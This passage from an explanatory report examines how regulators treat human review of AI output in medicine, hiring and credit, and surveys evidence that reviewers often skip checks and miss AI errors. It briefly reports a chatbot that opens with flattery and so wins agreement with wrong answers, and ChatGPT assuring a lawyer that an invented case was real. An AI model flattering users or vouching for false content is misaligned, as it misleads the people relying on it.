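### When the maker does not choose the user

To rank each pairing, the regulator must know who the users are. A maker can state who should use a product, but a doctor can still open a consumer chatbot, and a patient can borrow a login to a clinicians' tool or receive an answer copied from one. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) describes a *JAMA Internal Medicine* viewpoint article arguing that general-purpose language models are already in clinical use, probably meet the definition of a medical device, and remain largely unregulated. The KevinMD opinion article *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) says that symptom checkers and health chatbots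 shape what patients expect before they see a clinician.

Few of these products have been through FDA review. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, though Innolitics points to a possible exception in UpDoc, a narrow product cleared in December 2025. In UpDoc, a language model handles the conversation on top of a fixed protocol, and a clinician supervises. Most people who ask an AI system about their health are probably using a product that no regulator has ranked for risk.

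Even when a product has only one kind of user, the checks on its output can vary widely. In a paper for its digital health advisory committee, the FDA noted that mental-health chatbots may engage with patients with or without a health care provider's oversight. One patient might have a therapist who reads the conversations every week, while another has only the chatbot.

In the insulin example, suppose the maker intends the program for specialists, but half of its 1,000 suggestions go directly to patients. The specialists receive 20 of the 40 errors and miss 8, and the patients receive the other 20 and miss 19. That leaves 27 uncaught errors, but a regulator who assumed that only specialists used the program would expect 16. The total could be higher, because patients may describe their condition less completely than a specialist would and so get more wrong answers.

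A regulator could rank each product by the least knowledgeable person likely to use it. This would protect patients, but nearly every general chatbot would rank as a patient tool, and specialists' ability to check its output would not affect its tier. Ranking by the intended user would keep the lighter tier for specialists, but a maker could obtain it just by writing "for clinicians" on the label. The regulator could instead reserve the lighter tier for products whose makers control access, for example by verifying medical licences. Some users would still be unable to check answers outside their specialty, such as a cardiologist who asks about a skin rash.

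Crowell & Moring reads the paper as a sign that the FDA will judge products by their substance and context rather than their labels. Hall Render advises companies to consider realistic outputs and interactions as well as the stated use. If the FDA does this, an intended-user statement will matter less than it does under the CDS exemption.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. For example, independent clinicians might periodically review a sample of real questions and answers. For products that patients use alone, this would add an expert check that they can't make themselves. The review would come too late for a patient who had already acted on a wrong answer, but it would show how often answers are wrong, and the questions might reveal who is asking them.

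### The comments from industry and doctors

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, a news report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), is one of the most direct about checking. The Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers and foundation model developers, supports the idea of two axes but objects to how the FDA might use them.

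The Chamber mainly objects here to treating a function as higher risk simply because its user is a patient. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. It wants the FDA to consider the whole path from the output to the clinical decision, including how urgent the decision is, whether a person reviews the output, and how qualified the reviewer is.

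This is a better test than the word "patient" alone, and it is closer to the FDA's reasoning than it first appears, because both depend on whether somebody competent can stop an error. But a future appointment is a safeguard only if the patient waits for it, and the Chamber itself accepts that a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer doesn't make an output less directive. Even when a qualified reviewer is present, that doesn't show how many errors the reviewer catches. Until a maker shows otherwise with evidence about how its output is actually used, it seems reasonable to assume that patients catch few clinical errors.

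The Chamber also warns against abrupt lines between categories. If a small difference in how a maker describes a product led to much heavier regulation, companies would design products around the line instead of the risk. The Chamber asks for requirements that increase gradually, and for objective criteria and worked examples so that two reviewers would rank the same product alike. These requests conflict to some extent, since clear criteria tend to create lines, but the concern about abrupt lines is fair. A company could, for example, add a display of sources only to earn a lighter tier.

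The Chamber would rather use the grid to decide what evidence a maker needs than to assign a product's legal class. It also wants the FDA to settle whether a function is a device, including whether it qualifies for the CDS exemption, before ranking it. For professional software, the user's ability to check the output would then still affect both whether the FDA regulates the software and how much evidence it needs.

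The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Few commenters would disagree with that, but it doesn't settle how to rank a tool whose output its users can't check.

### Who answers for an error that nobody caught

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. In response to an earlier FDA request, hospitals and medical groups had already argued that manufacturers should monitor AI devices after sale, according to Healthcare Dive. In its discussion paper, the FDA leaves the division of responsibility open and asks what part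 clinicians, hospitals and professional societies should play in monitoring.

The providers' argument is in tension with Criterion 4, which assumes that a clinician can judge the basis of a recommendation. Both can be right if they concern different tasks. The maker is better placed to measure how often the software errs, because it can test the software on thousands of cases and discover, for example, that it often misjudges doses for older patients, a pattern that a single doctor might never see. The doctor is sometimes better placed to catch a particular error, because the doctor may know that the patient stopped taking a drug last week, which the maker cannot know. The tasks are connected, however, because a doctor who doesn't know where the software tends to fail also doesn't know which outputs most need checking.

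In October 2026 the AMA proposed dividing liability for patient harm from clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The proposal also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which determine who covers the losses. How liability is divided could affect how much doctors check the AI's output. If doctors bear all the liability, they have a strong reason to check but developers have less reason to reduce errors, and the incentives reverse if developers bear all of it.

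Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that some doctors want more protection. Depending on its terms, such a shield could conflict with the CDS exemption, which relies on doctors to check the AI's output. If doctors faced no liability for missing errors, they would have less reason to check, though an injured patient might still be able to sue the maker.

When a patient uses a tool alone, no clinician can share responsibility with the developer. The patient can't evaluate the software, often can't check its answer, and suffers the harm if the answer is wrong. The providers' argument for holding developers responsible is therefore strongest for products that patients use without a doctor, although the providers made it mainly on behalf of doctors.

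## Which other laws ease their rules when a person reviews the output?

Outside medicine, several laws on AI and data protection ease their rules when a person reviews the output or makes the final decision. This condition is looser than verifiability, because a person can review an output without being able to tell whether it is correct. Laws in these areas rarely mention whether a user can check an output.

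Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job. A program scores each one for suitability out of 100, and a recruiter looks at the score and the application before deciding whom to interview. If she reviews them all in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each applicant. Her review may put the program outside California's regulations, but it doesn't change the program's risk tier under the EU's AI Act, although the Act will require somebody to oversee the program.

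### The EU exempts minor tasks, whoever reviews them

The AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in its Annex III. They fall into eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Article 6(3) lets a maker exempt a listed system if its intended task is at least one of these:

1. A narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
2. Improving the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing a drafted text.
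3. Detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. The system must not be meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without "proper human review".
4. A preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these exceptions. Human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's use belongs in Annex III, because a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. A maker also can't exempt a system just by requiring somebody to review its output. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is minor.

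The recruiter's program would fail this test. The Commission does not accept scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, or a specific evaluation of a case as a preparatory one. The program also profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as likely performance at work. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever of the four tasks it performs, so the program would stay in that tier even if the recruiter spent an hour on each application.

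The EU rule is almost the reverse of the US clinical exemption, which can cover a recommendation for a particular patient as long as the clinician can review its basis. In the EU, a specific recommendation in a listed area rules out the preparatory exception even if the system displays every source. This avoids relying on an untested assumption about reviewers, but it gives makers less reason to help users check the output. For example, a hiring program that quotes the line of the application behind each judgement is in the same tier as one that shows only a number.

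Only the exception for detecting patterns mentions review. The European Commission gives the example of a system that compares officials' completed eligibility decisions with earlier decisions in similar cases. If the system flags a decision as unusual, a person must reconsider the evidence behind it together with the system's result. This review must be "meaningful and comprehensive", and the system must provide information about the discrepancy as well as flag it. The official decides before the system produces anything, so automation bias can't affect the first assessment, though it could affect the second. The Commission does not tell makers to test whether second reviewers are usually right.

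Makers decide for themselves whether an exception applies, much as they do under the US clinical exemption. Unlike makers of exempt clinical software, they must document their assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database, so authorities can at least find out which systems have claimed an exception. Authorities can also request the assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a maker that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The assessment must cover the system's purpose, the exception claimed and the absence of profiling, but it does not have to include evidence about reviewers.

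The draft guidelines also address two ways around the rules. A maker might split a hiring program into modules that each look procedural, but the European Commission would assess the modules together if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. A maker of a general-purpose system might exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service, but the Commission says this is not enough if the maker's examples or marketing promote those uses.

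### What applies in December 2026

The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 6(3), do not bind makers yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The regulation also shortened the registration entry for exempt systems but kept the duties to register and to document the assessment.

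The legislators blamed the postponement partly on late technical standards, which are meant to tell makers in detail how to comply. By October 2026, one standard, on quality management, had appeared and the others were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an updated timeline. Makers therefore have no finished European standard for human oversight. The rules also won't cover systems already on the market when they start to apply, unless a system's design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

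The Commission's guidelines are not binding either, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft on May 19, 2026. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026), it took comments until July 23 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

### Oversight as a duty under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of systems that remain high-risk, but does not ease their other rules in return. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Article 14 also explicitly requires the maker to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight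 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim, since the recruiter may understand the bias and still have only 72 seconds for each application. Article 14 sets no minimum review time or detection rate, so an employer could formally comply with a reviewer who misses most errors.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. If each person catches 60% of false matches and they err independently, 16 of every 100 false matches get past both, compared with 40 for one person. But both reviewers may make the same mistake, for example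 when two strangers look alike in a blurred photograph. The second review would then remove much less risk than the calculation suggests.

### Data protection law and the credit score that counted as a decision

Nominal human review was a problem in EU data protection law long before the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

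Article 22 doesn't apply if a person makes the decision, so an organisation could try to avoid it by having an employee approve every output. In guidelines revised in 2018, EU data protection authorities said that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also advise organisations to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage, but don't expect them to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

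The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the customer could not use Article 22 against the agency, and the bank would often be unable to explain how the agency had calculated the score.

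In SCHUFA, the court considered what banks did with the score, not just whether a bank employee was involved. The judgment concerns how much influence a score has, which is different from how well anyone has checked it. If a recruiter rejects nearly everyone who scores below 60, the vendor that calculates the scores may be making automated decisions. The employer's records could show this pattern fairly easily, but they couldn't show whether the recruiter's review works. A recruiter who follows a good score every time may make few mistakes, and one who often overrides it may be adding errors.

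The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

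These laws could leave job applicants worse off when a person briefly reviews the output. An employer that rejects applicants automatically has to offer them human intervention, but one whose recruiter glances at each score may owe them nothing under these provisions if the glance counts as meaningful. The brief review would then remove their right to a proper one. How well the UK test protects people depends largely on how regulators and courts interpret "meaningful".

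### California, Colorado and US federal agencies

California gives the clearest relief for human review. Its privacy regulations, completed in 2025, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including hiring. Technology does so if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must:

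- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A business that meets all three conditions is exempt from the duties that come with using the technology, such as telling people about it in advance, letting them opt out, and explaining on request how it was used. A business whose technology is covered can also, in some cases, avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. As adopted, the regulations give businesses that already use covered technology until January 1, 2027 to comply.

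California's definition describes a real review fairly well, since a recruiter who reads only the score would not qualify. A business that follows it faithfully has a checking rate (c in the formula for residual risk) near 100%. The definition does much less to ensure a high detection rate (d), because the business need not show that reviewers notice wrong scores. It also sets no minimum review time, so the employer is the first to decide whether 72 seconds is long enough to "analyse" an application, and a regulator may never examine that decision.

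Colorado doesn't offer the same exemption. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the state's 2024 law on high-risk AI. In *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a legal challenge by the company xAI delays it. The law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in areas such as employment, housing, lending and public benefits. To meet that standard, the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people.

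The law does not cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, as long as they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. This resembles the EU's exception for preparatory tasks and has a similar weakness. A summary with no score could still keep an applicant from getting an interview if it leaves out her last two jobs, and a recruiter who reads only the summary has nothing to check it against.

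The law firm ZwillGen points out that Colorado, unlike California, has no general exclusion for decisions that a person reviews. It suggests that a business might still argue that a system has no material influence if a person reviews every output alongside the inputs and applies independent judgement. That argument looks weak in the recruiter's case, because if she reads the applications in order of score, the program has probably already affected who gets an interview.

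In Colorado, review mostly comes after the decision. A person who receives an adverse outcome can request "meaningful human review", which the Colorado General Assembly defined in more detail than most legislatures. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the system's purpose, limitations, types of input and the main factors behind the output.

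Several of these items resemble what the FDA expects clinicians to receive. The requirement to consider primary evidence goes further and is closer to verification, because the reviewer has to return to the application itself. But the business has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could excuse a large employer that rejects thousands of people a month. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and businesses will usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The law required the attorney general to adopt rules on the right to review by January 1, 2027, which may settle how a business could show that a reviewer did not default to the output.

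US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It treats AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so adding a reviewer does not by itself ease the rules. For high-impact AI, agencies must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide human oversight. An agency could still argue that an output is one factor among many and not a principal basis. The classification therefore depends on how much influence the output has, as it does under the EU's exceptions.

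The table compares the six rules.

| Rule | Does human review bring relief? | Who must review? | Must anyone show that the review catches errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Not by itself; the system's task must be minor | A "proper" reviewer, for pattern detection only | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if a person really takes the decision | Someone with the authority and competence to change it | No, but a score that others draw on strongly can itself be the decision |
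| UK, 2025 Act | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful | The Act does not specify | No |
| California | Yes, if the reviewer meets three conditions | Someone who can interpret and analyse the output and change the decision | No |
| Colorado | No general relief | After an adverse outcome, a trained person who can override it | No, but the reviewer must not default to the output |
| OMB memorandum | No | Trained staff | No, but agencies must test and monitor the AI |

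### Green's objection and the best reply

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded, from experiments on people who work with algorithms, that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that if oversight doesn't work, a rule that relies on it makes flawed systems look acceptable without making them safer.

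Green is especially concerned about who is held responsible when an algorithm harms somebody. An agency can answer critics of a controversial algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision. If the algorithm then does harm, the vendor can say that its product only gave advice, and the agency can blame the employee who followed it. That employee may have had no say in buying the system, no way of seeing its flaws and too little time to look for them. Green writes about governments, but the same could easily happen to the recruiter.

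Even a poor check can catch some errors, which is a good reason to require review, but not to let it replace other safeguards. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 40 harmful errors, users caught 12. If testing before release would have halved the errors, testing alone would leave 20, and testing followed by the same review would leave 14. A law that accepts review instead of testing would leave 28.

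Green's objection is therefore much stronger against California's approach than against Article 14, which adds oversight to a system's other obligations. It still has some force there. If a government adopts a system only because a human is supposed to oversee it, the fair comparison is with how the government would have made the decisions without the system. Green's argument about legitimacy depends on how often this happens, which is hard to establish.

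Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) offer another reply in *Humans in the Loop*. They agree that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system carelessly, but they point out that a reviewer can do more than catch errors. The reviewer can also explain a decision, take responsibility for it, slow the process down or treat the applicant with some dignity. A rejected applicant might reasonably want to talk to somebody with the power to reconsider, even if that person is no better than the program at spotting mistakes. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which job the reviewer is there to do and to give the reviewer what they need to do it.

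This argument supports Colorado's right to a review after an adverse outcome well. It is weaker support for a rule that lowers a system's risk tier, because a courteous explanation doesn't reduce the number of wrong decisions. A regulator who relaxes safety requirements because a person is present is relying on that person to catch errors, whatever else the person contributes.

Before a government agency adopted an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. If a law applied the same rule to the employer, the employer would have to test whether recruiters with 72 seconds per application notice wrong scores. The test would be justified because the recruiters' review is the reason a regulator has exempted the program from scrutiny. The employer could fairly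 object that nobody tests recruiters who work without AI, but no such exemption depends on those recruiters.

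## Do people who can check AI output catch its errors?

Laws that ease their rules when a human reviews the output don't require evidence that reviewers catch errors. Researchers have found that people often skip the check, and that those who do check still miss many errors. Most studies record only the final decision, so it is harder to tell how much each failing contributes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) compiled 18 studies of people using AI. All 18 examined whether people relied on the AI's output, but only six examined whether they verified it. When a study records only that doctors accepted wrong diagnoses, the doctors may have rarely checked them (a low checking rate, c), or may have checked them and missed the errors (a low detection rate, d).

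### How often people check

In surveys, most people say they do little checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY, in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content, and a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees trusted the output without checking it. These figures depend on what respondents count as checking, and neither measures the share of outputs that people check.

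In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time, and a button that opened a web search. A browser extension recorded every page that participants visited.

On any given question, 36–38% of participants opened no other page, so at most about 63% checked the answer. Checking was largely a habit, since 82 people opened at least one ordinary web page (not an AI tool) on every question and 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to check. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on checking, so participants were not directing their checks at its errors.

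The chatbot's answers included working links to sources, but those links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. People who wanted to check an answer ran their own search. Their own search may well be the better check, since it doesn't depend on the chatbot's choice of source, but displaying sources therefore did very little here. The FDA's Criterion 4 and similar rules give makers credit for that kind of display.

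The rate of checking in everyday use could be lower. Participants knew that the extension was recording them, they had a search button in front of them, and most people who began the survey quit when asked to install the extension. Participants may also have opened pages without reading them. But the stakes were low, and people might check more when a mistake would have serious consequences for them.

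### How many errors they catch

The most direct recent test on doctors is a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, alongside their usual resources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

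Physicians with unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the flawed set. On a broader measure of diagnostic reasoning, the groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in correct first diagnoses on the three cases with flawed advice was about 29 percentage points, twice the overall gap.

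Some of that gap is help that the second group didn't get. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show that wrong advice is worse than none. It also doesn't separate c from d. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the AI, but that figure doesn't measure how many checked its advice.

Other experiments did include an unaided baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes one with 223 health care professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times more likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy significantly below the professionals' unaided level. Jabbour and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2023 *JAMA* study that asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right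 73.0% of the time. Seeing predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind its prediction, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the improvement could easily have been due to chance.

An earlier study of mammograms comes closest to isolating the detection rate. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The evidence needed to check each suggestion was the mammogram itself, which the radiologists had to read anyway, so c was close to 100%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

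| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures only approximate detection rates, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still pick the wrong rating. But even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, though they had the images in front of them. The experts in the EduPanel test did about as well, catching 44% of planted errors.

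In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who opened more ordinary web pages were not measurably more accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong. This result carries somewhat less weight because the researchers picked questions on which online sources conflict, and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from the search results. Anyone who searched was likely to find the same mistake again. Searching would surely help more with ordinary questions, but it will fail in the same way whenever the AI has repeated a popular error.

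### Lawyers and invented citations

Court filings offer a natural experiment on whether people who can check AI output catch its errors, because legal citations are among the easiest outputs to check. A lawyer can find out whether a case exists by searching for its name in a legal database, which takes a minute or two. Lawyers have the training and access to do this, and judges can punish them for mistakes. A lawyer who checks should catch close to 100% of invented cases, so when one reaches a judge, the most likely explanation is that nobody checked.

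In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. One of the lawyers had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that address AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

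Most of the people involved were representing themselves, and some may not have known how to look up a case, but lawyers should know how. The legal-data company Vaquill AI (2026) counted the US entries in October and found 885 that involved self-represented litigants and 587 that involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in Britain to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers.

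None of these figures is a rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained only real citations or how many fake citations went unnoticed. If US lawyers filed a million AI-assisted documents in the period that produced those 361 entries, about 0.04% of the documents led to an entry. If they filed 10,000, about 3.6% did. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The database can't be used to calculate how often lawyers check citations, but it does show that some don't, even though checking is easy, they have a professional duty to do it and they risk a penalty if they don't.

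The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models, which would mean that the tools invent fewer cases (a lower p in the formula for residual risk), not that lawyers check more. The later counts may still rise as more decisions come to light. Invented cases are also only the simplest kind of error. Charlotin's entry for a November 2025 case in the UK's Upper Tribunal lists one fabrication and four misrepresentations of case law. Lawyers have to read the judgment to find a misrepresentation, so those who confirm only that the case exists will miss it.

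Every entry in the database is also an error that somebody eventually caught. In court, the opposing lawyer has a strong motive to look for mistakes, and the judge may look too. A patient whose doctor accepts a wrong recommendation usually has nobody else looking for the mistake.

The American Bar Association (ABA) advised in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) that how much lawyers should verify AI output "will necessarily depend" on the tool and the task. Before submitting material to a court, lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors. But if a lawyer uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts, and has checked a sample of the summaries against the originals and found them accurate, the lawyer need not necessarily review the rest by hand.

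Checking a random sample of a tool's summaries is a sensible use of a lawyer's time, and it at least bases the decision to check less on a measurement. But a small sample can't rule out rare errors. If 6% of the summaries were wrong, a random sample of 50 would contain no wrong ones about one time in twenty. The sample also provides little evidence of how the tool will perform after its next update.

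A tool's reputation is an even weaker reason to check its output less. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17–33% in AI research products made for lawyers, even though these products retrieve real documents before answering. A US appeals court warned in April 2026, in a case where a lawyer had used such a product, that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers.

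### Why people skip checks and miss errors

Checking takes effort, and the effort usually finds nothing. For somebody weighing only their own interests, a check is worthwhile if

p × d × L > k

where p and d are the error and detection rates as before, L is what an uncaught error would cost that person, and k is the cost of checking. Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and a citation takes three minutes to look up, so k is $15. The median sum that courts have ordered US lawyers to pay in the database is $3,000. If judges and opponents notice half of all invented citations, L is $1,500. A look-up that never fails then breaks even when 1% of the citations are invented. If a better model invents only 0.1%, the look-up saves the lawyer an average of $1.50 and still costs $15.

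The calculation leaves out the lawyer's reputation and the client's case, which are good reasons to check. But it shows how a person can skip a check that is well worth making for everyone affected. A doctor faces a similar situation, since the patient bears most of the harm from a missed error.

Experiments support the idea that the effort of checking affects whether people catch an AI's errors. In five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. They accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made the advice easier to check than the maze was to solve, and when a correct answer earned them more money. Some of what looks like blind trust is therefore a decision about whether checking is worth the effort, which designers can influence by making the advice easier to check.

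Checking is harder to fit in when time is short, but the evidence on time pressure is thinner than the FDA's firm position on urgent software would suggest. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, one of three lawyers behind a brief with invented authorities said he had received it at the last minute. The judge found that all three had broken professional rules but fined only the other two. However, a lawyer facing discipline has an obvious reason to blame a lack of time. The Qazi trial gave every physician the same 75 minutes, so it can't show what effect more time would have had.

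A good record also makes people check less. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility. Such trust is often reasonable. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation above average had about 70% higher odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, and about 30% lower odds when it was wrong. Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Participants whose chatbot used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer.

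Even people who check every output may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as an airport screener looks for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to conclude that nothing is there.

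Experts show this low-prevalence effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 cancer cases into a hospital's ordinary breast screening over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. When six radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

If users miss errors in AI output at the rates that Wolfe and colleagues measured, the share of errors they catch (d) will fall as models improve. Suppose users check 1,000 outputs. A model that is wrong 10% of the time makes 100 errors, and users miss 16. A model that is wrong 1% of the time makes 10 errors, and users miss 3. The number of errors falls tenfold, but the number that users miss falls only about fivefold.

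The better model is still clearly safer, since people can't miss more errors than it makes. But checking removes only 70% of the risk, compared with 84% with the weaker model. If users also check less often, as Lijo's ideal worker does, checking removes even less.

The published experiments probably overstate how often people catch AI errors in practice, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect). Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases, Yazan and colleagues made half of the answers wrong, and 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong. A commercial product might err far less often, and its users could then catch a smaller share of its errors than participants did. It is uncertain how far this applies to text, since a reader who knows the subject may notice a false sentence without searching for it, while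 a faint shadow on an X-ray is harder to notice that way.

### When an explanation helps

Fok and Weld argued that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the answer, and used maze examples to show how this differs from reviewing the basis for an answer. Later work on language models is mostly consistent with this. In a large 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues single out, an explanation alone made people rely more on the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. It also made the response seem better and led people to ask fewer follow-up questions. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources, which make an answer easier to check, or when a wrong explanation visibly contradicted itself.

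The highlighted X-rays in the *JAMA* experiment are also consistent with this. They showed clinicians which areas of the image the model had used but not whether the patient had pneumonia, so the clinicians still had to make the diagnosis.

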